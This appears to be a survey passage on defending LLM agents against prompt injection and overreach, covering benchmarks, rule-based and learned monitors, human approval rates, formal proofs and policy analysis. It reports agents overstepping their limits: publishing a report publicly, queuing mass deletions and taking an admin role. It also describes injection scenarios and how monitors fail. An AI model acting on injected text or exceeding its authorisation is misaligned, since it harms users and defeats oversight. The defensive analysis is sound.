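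| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 13.3% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% | 70.0% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% | 28.3% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models because its planner writes the whole program before reading the instructions the task depends on. Its perfect security score therefore means little. Tool Filter has a model choose the tools at the start, so it removed tools that only became necessary later. Progent can update its policy as it goes, but it struggled to assign the right permissions with so many tools, and its errors accumulated until it blocked almost every useful one. DRIFT also starts from a plan, but its validator can allow departures from it, which probably explains why it kept the most utility of the four.

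The detectors did no better overall. ProtectAI and PIGuard could not distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones and blocked nearly everything. PromptGuard2 let ordinary tasks through, but when it detected an injection, it discarded the entire tool result, including the information the agent needed. It still missed enough attacks that 27% succeeded.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Progent gave up a lot of utility for a small gain in security. It cut the attack success rate from 0.9% with no defence to 0.2%, but lowered utility by 55 percentage points. These attacks followed a well-known template. Attacks using a template that Li and colleagues adapted to the scenarios succeeded 3.0% of the time against the undefended model. They acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models and say their main aim was to measure utility.

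CaMeL's zero may also be partly due to the setup. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that CaMeL needs a description of what each tool returns, because its planner writes code to process results it hasn't seen. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit this, and CaMeL needed it to reach reasonable utility. Better descriptions would help with predictable instructions such as the bank's, because a planner could write a branch for them in advance, but not with a friend's email that lists things to buy.

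Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, reran AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini and got similar results. Without attacks, their starting agent completed 27 of the 60 tasks. It completed none with CaMeL, 3 with either Progent or Tool Filter, and 9 with DRIFT. With ROPE, which checks the source of each sensitive value, it completed 18, though ROPE's designers had reported the equivalent of 22. Attacks succeeded against ROPE in 24 of 560 cases (4.3%), compared with 0.2% to 0.3% in its designers' tests. With the monitor AgentWatcher, the agent completed 23 tasks and every attack failed, but when an attack was present it finished its legitimate task only 9% of the time, compared with 36% for the starting agent.

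A defence can evidently be secure without losses this large, at least on AgentDyn's tasks and against attacks that don't adapt to it. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) used an automated search to improve the program that surrounds the model, tuning it on AgentDojo. Without further tuning, the resulting system completed 75.0% of AgentDyn's tasks, and no attack succeeded.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

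It is somewhat understandable that detectors flag AgentDyn's helpful instructions, since they are instructions. Detectors also flag text that only shares some words with injections. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced an early test for this, NotInject, with 339 harmless sentences that each contain one to three words much more common in injections than in ordinary text.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) built a larger test from 1,472 harmless prompts. They selected 872 prompts about topics such as security or system prompts from public collections of chats and instructions. They wrote the other 600, which include security lessons, technical documentation and fiction. Two people checked a sample of 200 and disagreed only once about whether a prompt was harmless.

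The best detector they trained had an F₁ score of 0.988 on ordinary test data. This score combines precision P, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, with recall R, the share of attacks that the detector flags:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The same detector flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless inputs but 31% of the security-related prompts from public collections and 48% of those written for the test. A developer who looked only at the F₁ score would not expect this, because such prompts are rare in ordinary test data.

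Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. In one training run, 32% of the harmless prompts scored above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would still flag them. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three detectors and found none that kept F₁ at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. The lowest average share flagged at that F₁ was 22.6%. Training on more harmless look-alikes nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts they had written, but left the rate on public prompts far above 10%.

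A fixed list of suspicious words and patterns also did badly, flagging 23% of the harmless prompts and catching only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test data. Deterministic rules that depend on wording therefore have this problem too.

These rates come from prompts chosen to be difficult. An assistant that handles hotel bookings would rarely encounter such text, while one that sorts a security team's mail would do so constantly. Some newer models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false positive rates between 0% and 10.6% for several general safety models, with the highest rate on sentences containing three trigger words. But a model can also have a low false positive rate because it flags little overall. In Shire and Kim's tests, the general safety model Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer harmless prompts than the specialized detectors they trained, but it caught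 only 42% of injections.

### Prudentia and the number of approvals

When a rule can't settle a case, the guardrail can refer it to a person instead of blocking it, and a fair comparison should count how often this happens. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft proposed two measures for this, along with Prudentia, an agent designed to do well on them.

Let v be the number of an agent's tool calls in a task that break the policy and so need a person's approval. The human-in-the-loop load, or HITL load, is the total of v over all the tasks the agent completes. The task completion rate with at most k approvals is

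TCR@k = (tasks completed with v ≤ k) / (all tasks)

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes one without approval, one with a single approval and one with three, and fails the last. Its HITL load is 4, its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50% and its TCR@3 is 75%. TCR@∞ allows any number of approvals, so it is also 75%.

These measures make Kolluri and colleagues' objection to earlier comparisons precise. Earlier papers set a rule-based agent's TCR@0 against the TCR@∞ of an unprotected agent, which in a real product would have to ask before each consequential call. AgentDyn's re-tests have a similar bias, because Li and colleagues instructed the agents to finish without asking for confirmation. A design that refers doubtful calls to a person got no credit for it. (Approvals would not have saved CaMeL, whose programs lacked the necessary steps.)

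Prudentia builds on FIDES, but its planner also has access to each tool's policy. Before opening a hidden text, the planner must give a reason and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can then request the user's endorsement of the text, or read it without endorsement if no later call requires a trusted context.

One comparison on AgentDojo covered four agents. The basic agent asks for approval before every consequential call. The basic agent with labels, FIDES and Prudentia ask only when a call breaks the policy.

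| Model and agent | No approvals (TCR@0) | At most one (TCR@1) | Any number (TCR@∞) | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, basic | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| o3-mini, basic with labels | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| o3-mini, FIDES | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| o3-mini, Prudentia | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| GPT-5, basic | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5, basic with labels | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
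| GPT-5, FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5, Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed as many tasks without any approval as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. It needed about one approval for every eleven tasks it completed, while the basic agent needed about three for every four tasks. Using labels without changing how the agent plans reduced the need for approvals by about a third with o3-mini and a fifth with GPT-5.

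The benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before acting, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, fewer than FIDES at 50.3%. The HITL load can also mislead on its own, because tasks that an agent fails add nothing to it. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a much lower load than the basic agent (7.8 versus 59.4), but it also completed fewer tasks (56.3% versus 72.2%).

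Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit pages with injections in posts. Prudentia needed no approvals, and no attack succeeded. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. These tasks suit the design unusually well, because the agent only has to comment on a post or upvote it and never needs to read the hidden text. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Prudentia cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as the basic agent with labels, but never more than about six US cents.

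The measures assume that a person would approve every legitimate call and stop every malicious one. They also count each approval equally, although endorsing a long email takes more care than confirming one recipient. If real reviewers approve almost everything, an agent with a high HITL load is less safe than these results imply.

### How well people decide

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command. The study also tested auto mode on the same commands. A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured, and the dangerous commands never ran.

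| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands. Having a tester review every command as well would have raised that to only 89.6%. The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

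The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the study's design limits what we can conclude from it. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it in support of making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. The study also used only clearly dangerous commands. Auto mode does much worse when the danger depends on what the user authorized: it missed 17% of real cases of excess initiative and 81% of unsafe actions in a stress test. The 89% figure also doesn't measure how much harmless work the monitor blocks.

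Evidence from ordinary use suggests that people approve by habit. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 97% of permission requests, but only 61% of the plans it shows them. Plans are rarer and easier to understand, although users may reject one because they prefer another approach. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Among 290 reports of agents damaging files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found 80 in which the user had approved actions automatically and 31 in which the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

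Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

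Better information makes reviewers more careful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injection makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

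With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. A full log of earlier steps lowered this to 32.5%. A version that combined the same facts into one sentence, stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, lowered it to 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from the extra information, and the difference between the log and the sentence could be due to chance. Compared with the ordinary prompt, participants took about twice as long with the one-sentence version and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

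Even with ordinary prompts, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them cause to pay attention. In real work, dangerous requests are rare, and a reviewer usually approves many harmless ones before seeing a dangerous one. This supports Kolluri and colleagues' aim of asking for approval less often. But Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer requests alone won't make reviewers reliable.

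Users could instead settle doubtful cases in advance by writing rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people with no software background. All supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions, 7 of them beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and the rest chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

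Protection was weakest in the group that set its own rules. It blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the model's review. Fixed rules reliably enforce decisions made in advance, but people had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because the user approved them when asked. The rules did reduce requests from 18 to about 11 per person.

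### What a rule cannot see

Rules on actions cannot prevent harm that consists only of text. Suppose a user who received an invoice by email asks the assistant whether the new bank details are genuine. A hidden instruction in the email makes the assistant answer that the supplier has confirmed them, and the user makes the payment personally. The agent has made no forbidden call, and perhaps no call at all except to read the email. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude such attacks from its goals.

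The user can also be the source of the harm. FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia all treat the user's request as trusted, so they are not meant to stop someone who asks for instructions for making a weapon. The answer needs no tool, and no label marks the request as suspect. Recognizing such a request requires judging what the text means, as a conversation classifier does.

A rule also can't tell whether a permitted action is what the user wanted. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about this as well as about formal permission, and the study recommends that permission systems keep the two apart. Anthropic describes three cases from its own work that show why:

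- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- An agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.
- A user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

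Auto mode stopped all three. A network rule could have blocked the public site, and a list of permitted roles could have prevented the last case, if someone had written them in advance. The mass deletion is harder to block with a rule, because an agent that manages computing jobs may legitimately need to stop many of them.

Labels help with forbidden combinations of permitted steps, but they can be too coarse for the user's restriction. In the auditor scenario, the summary totals and the full rows come from the same invoices, so a label that records only the source is the same for both. A rule based on that label has to either block the totals or release the rows. Hossain and colleagues' system also records how the agent made each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their tests. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to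 5.0%.

### What a monitor cannot see

A learned monitor can judge whether an action fits a request, but only from the facts it receives. In auto mode's stress test, even a better model could not have determined from the commands alone who owned the jobs and branches. The surrounding program can supply missing facts, as it now does for auto mode, but only those a developer thought to include. Rules are limited in the same way, since they cover only the actions their author thought to forbid.

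A learned monitor can also miss a change in consent. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a newsletter to every customer, and one customer has since withdrawn permission to receive it. If the withdrawal is recorded only in a customer database, a monitor that sees only the user's request and the tool call would not detect the problem. A fixed rule that looks up each recipient in that database just before sending would catch the withdrawal without analyzing the newsletter's content.

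Giving the monitor the whole record also exposes it to hostile text. Another option is to flag missing information. Hossain and colleagues' system returns "unknown" when its record of a file's history is incomplete, instead of treating the action as safe. The strict version they tested blocks unknown cases as well as violations, so gaps in the record also stop legitimate work.

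## What can be proved, tested and explained

Developers can sometimes prove that a fixed rule holds in every case. To find what a learned monitor will miss before an attacker does, they mostly depend on tests, which cover a tiny sample of the possible cases. The two kinds of guardrail also leave different records for someone who later has to explain a decision.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program run and can only stop it. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far and what it is about to do. It doesn't know what the program will do later or what it would have done with different data. If p(σ) means that the run σ is acceptable, an enforceable policy has to meet three conditions:

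1. **It judges each run on its own.** A system complies if and only if p(σ) is true for every run σ it can produce.
2. **Nothing can repair a violation.** If p(τ) is false for an unfinished run τ, it stays false however the run continues.
3. **Every violation shows at a definite moment.** If p(σ) is false, it is already false after some finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, and it then stops the program at the first attempt to send a message.

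A ban on revealing secrets fails the first condition. Suppose an agent answers "no" to a stranger's question. The answer reveals something about a private file only if different file contents would have changed the answer. A monitor can't check this because it sees only the run that happened. It can enforce a stricter rule instead, as FIDES does when it blocks any message whose label is too restrictive for the recipient. This rule prevents the leaks that its labels track, but it also blocks some messages that reveal nothing. Better engineering can reduce this loss of utility, but no monitor of this kind can block exactly the messages that reveal secrets.

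A monitor also can't make an agent finish its work. "The agent must eventually pay the invoice" fails the third condition, because any unfinished run might still end in a payment. Adding a deadline fixes this, because the violation is definite once the deadline passes. But the monitor can't prevent that violation, because the deadline will pass even if it stops the agent. It could enforce a limit on the number of steps, since it can stop the agent from taking the next one.

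Most agent guardrails refuse a call and let the agent try something else. Schneider argues that allowing another attempt doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies. A monitor that can hold actions back and add some of its own can enforce more policies. For example, it can release a payment only together with the entry that records it.

These limits depend on what a monitor can observe, not how it decides, so they also apply to learned monitors. A trained model can guess what an agent will do next, but it can't guarantee that the guess is right.

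Adding restrictions never breaks a safety property. So two monitors running together enforce both of their policies, and a developer can split a complicated policy into simple ones. For the same reason, a monitor that immediately stops every program satisfies every safety property.

### Relative security

Many attackers use prompt injection to steal secrets, so proofs about leaks would still be useful. The classical requirement, noninterference, is that nothing an outsider sees may depend on private data. Dongol points out that this rules out useful agents, such as an assistant that tells anyone who requests a meeting when the user is available. Writing an exception for each intended disclosure would mean a new policy for every task.

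In November 2026, Dongol proposed comparing the agent with a twin instead. The twin carries out the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The idea comes from processor security, where researchers compare a processor that runs instructions ahead of time with one that runs them in order.

An agent leaks the difference between two secrets if an attacker who sends the same emails in both cases gets different messages back. The agent is relatively secure if the twin can leak every difference the agent can, possibly in response to a different email. The twin's behaviour takes the place of a written policy on what the agent may disclose.

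Suppose an email tells the assistant "send your calendar", and the assistant obeys. The attacker could have got the same calendar by sending a genuine meeting request, so sending it doesn't count as an extra leak. If the email also asks for a password-reset code and the assistant sends it, that counts as an extra leak, because no email would make the twin reveal the code.

The definition is sometimes too permissive. For example, a task might let an outsider submit one guess at a secret number and have the agent reply whether it is right. If an injection makes the agent send the number itself, the agent still passes, because for any two numbers, some guess would have let the attacker tell them apart through the twin. Yet the attacker learned in one message what could have taken thousands of guesses. Dongol also defines a stricter version, in which the twin's input can't depend on the secret,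 and the agent fails it.

### The revocation theorem

Dongol's main theorem is that an injection adds no leak if the monitor revokes every tool an injection can call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never grants any of them back. This holds for every plan, whichever texts the model treats as instructions. This requirement resembles Schneider's ban on sending after a file read, with an untrusted email in place of the file.

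The proof compares the agent with its twin, which behaves the same way but never makes the extra calls that come from obeying an injection. The agent can't obey text it hasn't read, and from the first read onwards the monitor refuses those calls without the attacker noticing. The twin can therefore wait while the agent makes a refused call, and the attacker sees the same messages from both. The proof also holds under the stricter definition.

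The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Trusted software carries out a plan that was complete before the first untrusted read, and the model can't skip or change its steps.
- Every tool call and every read of untrusted content passes through the monitor.
- The attacker can't see refused calls or write to sources that the plan trusts.
- Each injection causes a single call, and the model's decisions about when to obey follow a schedule that doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
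- The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. A difference in the number of messages doesn't count as a leak by itself.
- The run ends. For an agent that runs forever, the model must not keep obeying injections forever.

The assumption about single calls matters because an agent that can run code may follow an injected instruction by running a whole program. Revocation is then enough only if a sandbox discards everything the program writes. Otherwise the program can put the secret in a variable that the plan sends later.

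A plan can also revoke a tool in a separate step, and then the order of the steps is critical. In Dongol's example, an agent with a sending tool reads an untrusted email and a secret.

| Revocation | Order of steps | What an injected message can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Revoke the tool, then read the email | Nothing |
| Middle | Read the email, revoke the tool, read the secret | Private data already in memory |
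| Late | Read the email, read the secret, revoke the tool | The secret as well |

The middle version can still leak data, even though the agent loses the tool before it reads the secret. Agents often keep data from earlier sessions, and the model can send that data as soon as it has read the email. A separate revocation step therefore has to come before the first untrusted read. Alternatively, a monitor can revoke the tool automatically as part of the read, so the model has no chance to use it afterwards.

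An assistant that handles one email after another needs its sending tool back for the next request. If the monitor restores the tool while the previous email is still in the model's context, the model may follow instructions in that email. The assistant first has to start a new session that erases everything the model has retained from the old one.

Dongol's framework also covers spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize it. No marking scheme meets the framework's criterion, because the proof allows for a model that follows instructions in marked text. Spotlighting may still help with a particular model, but that needs to be tested.

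### Approving a tool and approving a call

Revocation prevents an agent from replying to an email it has just read. The user can approve an exception, but what the approval protects depends on exactly what the user approves.

Suppose that when Alice approves a reply, the monitor allows only the next call to the sending tool. After she approves one, but before the plan sends it, the model follows an instruction in an email it has read to "send the private data". The monitor lets the private data through. This call uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks the reply Alice wanted to send.

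If Alice instead approves the exact call, including the recipient and the text, an injected call can get through only if it is identical to her reply. At worst, an injection can send her reply slightly early, which reveals very little, and only to an attacker who can time messages precisely.

In the invoice example, the prompt "Allow this assistant to make a payment?" has the weakness of the first kind of approval. If the prompt instead specifies a payment of €1,240 to a particular account, and approval permits only that payment, the user will get the transaction shown on the screen, though it may still be fraudulent.

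### What these proofs leave out

Dongol judged 25 small example agents this way. AI models helped write the proofs, but the proof checker Isabelle verified every one, so any remaining doubt is mostly about how well the assumptions describe a real system.

The framework's largest exclusion is harm that doesn't leak data. If an injection makes the agent pay the wrong account or delete a file, the attacker may learn nothing about the user's data, in which case relative security isn't violated. The framework also excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, including most coding agents, because without a fixed plan there is no twin to compare them with. It doesn't cover mistakes by the planner, malicious tool descriptions, or tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

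A monitor that blocks every call also passes, because the twin runs under the same monitor and can't do anything either. Dongol therefore advises developers to check separately that the agent still completes its tasks.

Partial restrictions can make a secure agent insecure by this definition, although tightening the rules can never violate a safety property. Suppose the plan calls for sending a report to an outsider, and an injection makes the agent leak the same report through a web request. The agent is relatively secure, since the outsider would have received the report anyway. If the developer revokes the sending tool, the twin no longer reveals the report, and the web request becomes an extra leak. Anyone who changes the tools or the monitor therefore has to redo the proof.

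### Checking a policy against every request

Proofs about whole agents are rare, but developers can already analyse the rules that restrict them. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon's cloud business AWS, is designed for such analysis. A Cedar policy consists of rules that permit or forbid requests, and a request goes through only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it.

Testing such a policy means trying particular requests, such as Bob's request to edit a certain folder. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes tools that translate the policy into a logical formula and pass it to an SMT solver, the kind of program Progent uses to compare policies. The solver checks all possible requests at once. It can determine whether two policies are equivalent, whether a change grants any new permission, and whether a rule has no effect because another rule overrides it.

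In AWS's example, a photo-sharing application has a single rule, which a developer wants to split up to make it easier to read. In simplified form, the original is:

```
permit if the user owns the photo
       or (it is a PNG or JPG file and not private)
```

The developer's new version has three rules:

```
permit if the user owns the photo
permit if it is a PNG or JPG file
forbid if the photo is private
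```

The analysis shows that the new version is more restrictive than the old one, although the two look equivalent. In Cedar, a ban overrides every permission, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. Dropping the ban and adding "unless the photo is private" to the second rule fixes this, and the solver then confirms that the versions are equivalent. Test requests would have caught the mistake only if they had included an owner opening a private photo.

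The analysis tools can have bugs of their own. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a framework for proving that they are correct. The proofs show that if an analysis finds no violation, none exists, and that if it reports one, it can produce a real request that demonstrates it. Torlak took one working day to prove this for five analyses that AWS uses, although building the framework had taken about 660 hours. The proofs still assume that the solver is correct.

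A demonstration tool built on the framework found possible mistakes in three of eight published example applications, namely rules that were redundant or that other rules made ineffective. The solver typically took less than 40 milliseconds per query.

Cedar allows this kind of analysis because it leaves out features that would make the analysis unreliable. FORGE's rules, written in Datalog, can follow influence through any number of steps, which Cedar's rules are not built to do. But Palumbo and colleagues concede that offline checks of such rules are not always complete, so a developer who wants richer rules may have to accept weaker guarantees about them.

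The payment assistant's developer could use the solver to check whether the policy allows any request to pay an account outside the supplier database. If the solver finds no such request, the wording of an email cannot cause such a payment, provided the surrounding program enforces the policy on every payment.

### When the policy itself is wrong

A solver can check a policy against another policy or a written property, but not against what the author meant. Palumbo and colleagues note the same limitation in FORGE, which allows an unsafe action if the policy permits it, and the guarantee still holds.

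Developers increasingly have language models write policies from ordinary prose, which makes this gap more important. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome et al., 2026) measured how often the resulting policies match the intended ones. When a model wrote Cedar policies directly, 132 of 200 (66%) permitted exactly the right requests. The paper's system first breaks the requirements into small conditions that a person or another model approves, then has the model revise the policy until a solver confirms that it meets them. With the same model, this raised the number to 178 (89%).

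The remaining 22 policies show how a verified policy can still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a musician wants her band members to be able to download her new album. If the policy describes users by their role, it may permit downloads by anyone whose role is "band member", including members of other bands. The solver can prove that the policy follows this condition. Once a reviewer has approved the wrong description, no later check can detect the error.

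Even a correct rule can fail if its terms are too narrow. Schneider warns that a ban on sending after reading a file works only if the monitor detects every way of sending and every way of reading. For example, an agent might send data by loading an image, which a rule that covers only the email tool would miss. A rule can also fail when incoming data is mislabeled, because it is then applied correctly to false information.

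### What a clean test shows

Tests are the main evidence for learned monitors, and a test in which every attack fails is easy to overrate. Suppose each attack has an unknown chance p of success. The chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. To keep an attacker's overall chance below 1% over a thousand attempts, the rate would have to be about 0.001%. Showing that it is that low would take about 300,000 independent attacks that all fail.

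An upper bound on the attack success rate calculated this way assumes that the attacks are independent, and repeated ones usually aren't. Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and all 720 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.4%. If every repetition of a scenario had to end the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be about 4%. The appropriate figure lies somewhere between the two, depending on how much the outcome varies when the same attack runs again.

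In an experiment with a small open model, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that repeated attempts made an injection much more likely to succeed, even when the prompt stayed the same. The most effective type of injection worked about half the time. An attacker who tried ten different prompts of this type would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for an attacker who sent one prompt ten times. Other models may behave differently.

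Ten identical tests of a fixed rule count as one, because its answer doesn't vary.

Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to agents, because an automated check that tests only for stolen data will count a run with a deleted file as clean.

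The bound also covers only attacks like the tested ones, and no number of clean trials extends it to an adaptive attacker.

### The same action with and without permission

Another weakness of a test consisting only of attacks is that a monitor can pass it by blocking everything. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called AuthorizationPairs, designed to prevent this. Each of its 50 scenarios describes one operation, such as a refund, in four situations, two that make it lawful and two that make it forbidden. For example, an employee may issue the refund while a manager's delegation is active, but not after the manager has withdrawn it. Since the operation is the same in all four, a monitor can't do well by learning that refunds are usually fine or usually suspicious.

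Three security experts labelled the 200 situations and initially agreed on 186. Two of the eight monitors tested, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 test cases correctly. These cases come from only 40 scenarios, so a monitor with a perfect score could still have an error rate of several percent on new scenarios. A monitor trained to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, presumably because nothing in a request for an unauthorized refund looks harmful.

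A second, harder part of the benchmark contains 1,215 test requests from public examples for Cedar and OpenFGA, another system for access rules. The models received each request with the rules and the relevant facts. The correct answers came from the policy engines, which are the programs that apply such rules. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of the requests, GPT-OSS Safeguard on 84.2% and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on 69.4%. The table shows their errors and the results when two models judged in turn and both had to agree.

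| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Lawful requests approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |

The best model's one wrong approval let a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it, although the rules gave him no access to the folder. Adding GPT-OSS Safeguard as a second reviewer removed this error but also blocked 171 lawful requests. That would be worthwhile only if one wrong approval did more damage than 171 wrong refusals. The value of a second reviewer depends heavily on which model reviews first. Adding the best model after the weakest one removed 260 wrong approvals and only 8 lawful ones.

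A policy engine would have answered all 1,215 requests correctly, since its answers defined what was correct. Where an organization already has formal rules and reliable facts, a model can at best match the engine. Learned monitors are more useful for permissions that are stated only in ordinary language, as in the benchmark's first part.

### Refusals that were really failures

Jing and colleagues also found that a monitor can look strict because it isn't working. They asked models to list the policy's requirements and the evidence in a structured form before deciding on each operation. Qwen3.5-9B often produced answers that the surrounding program couldn't read. In three runs of 160 cases, 117 to 124 of its answers were unusable, and even Qwen3.5-27B, without its usual reasoning step, produced 48 to 50 unusable answers. The program blocked the operation each time, which is sensible when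 a check fails.

As a result, the smaller model appeared very secure. In one run it let through none of the 80 forbidden operations, but it correctly refused only 22. Unreadable answers blocked the other 58. The same fault blocked lawful work, and only 10 of the 80 lawful operations went ahead.

The researchers then forced the model to write its answers in a fixed format. In that run, all forbidden operations still failed, while 71 permitted ones succeeded. Both versions would have received a perfect score if only blocked attacks had been counted.

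The repair did not make the model's judgment reliable. In three repeats of the test with some randomness in the output, the smaller model allowed 6, 0 and 3 forbidden operations. With a simpler prompt that asked only for a decision, it allowed 3, 0 and 14, and the number of lawful operations it allowed ranged from 41 to 71.

A change can also improve the total while blocking some lawful operations that used to work. In an earlier comparison, switching from the simple prompt to the fixed format let 13 more lawful operations through but blocked 2 that had previously worked, including a delegated refund. Jing and colleagues therefore recommend choosing in advance a set of lawful requests that must keep working and rejecting any update that breaks one of them, even if the average improves.

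### The records each kind leaves

After a harmful payment, or a legitimate one that didn't go through, somebody will want to know why. When a fixed rule blocks an action, the system can record the complete reason. FORGE, for example, can return a trace of the rule that applied and the facts that triggered it. For the invoice, the trace might show that the rule on payment recipients blocked the payment because the account number came from an outside email and is not in the supplier database.

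An auditor can check a rule's decision by running the rule again on the same facts, and can change one fact at a time to see which facts affected it. AutoCedar also links each condition in a rule to the sentence in the requirements it came from, so someone who finds a bad rule can tell whether the requirement was wrong or was translated incorrectly.

Approved actions often leave less to examine. If a system allows everything that no rule forbids, the record of a harmful action may show only that no rule applied. That record is accurate, and the developer can use it to identify which kind of rule is missing, but there is no decision about that action to examine.

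A learned monitor produces a score, a written reason or both. A score of 0.91 shows how strongly the monitor flagged an action, but not what in the action raised the score. A written reason is easier to read and may well point an investigator to the problem. But the model generates that reason too, and nothing guarantees that it names what determined the verdict. A monitor might write that it blocked a payment because the user never mentioned the account, when an unusual word in the request triggered the block.

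An investigator can test a written reason by changing the fact it cites. Suppose the stated reason for blocking a payment is that the user's request didn't include the account number. If the monitor still blocks the payment after the number is added, the reason was at best incomplete. AuthorizationPairs applies the same method on a larger scale by changing only the permission. Because verdicts can vary from run to run, the investigator has to run each version several times, and the result is a tendency rather than a proof.

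An investigator can test a model's reason for a decision only if the log contains enough to repeat that decision. Jing and colleagues stored each input exactly as the model received it, together with the raw answer and the model's version and settings. They also recorded whether the answer was usable, which they needed to separate refusals from failures. If the provider has since withdrawn that version of the model, the investigator can read the old reason but can no longer test it.

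A rule's record shows which facts the rule used, but not whether they were true. If the supplier database contained a fraudster's account number, investigators would have to start there and find out who had added it.

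## Systems that combine rules and learned monitors

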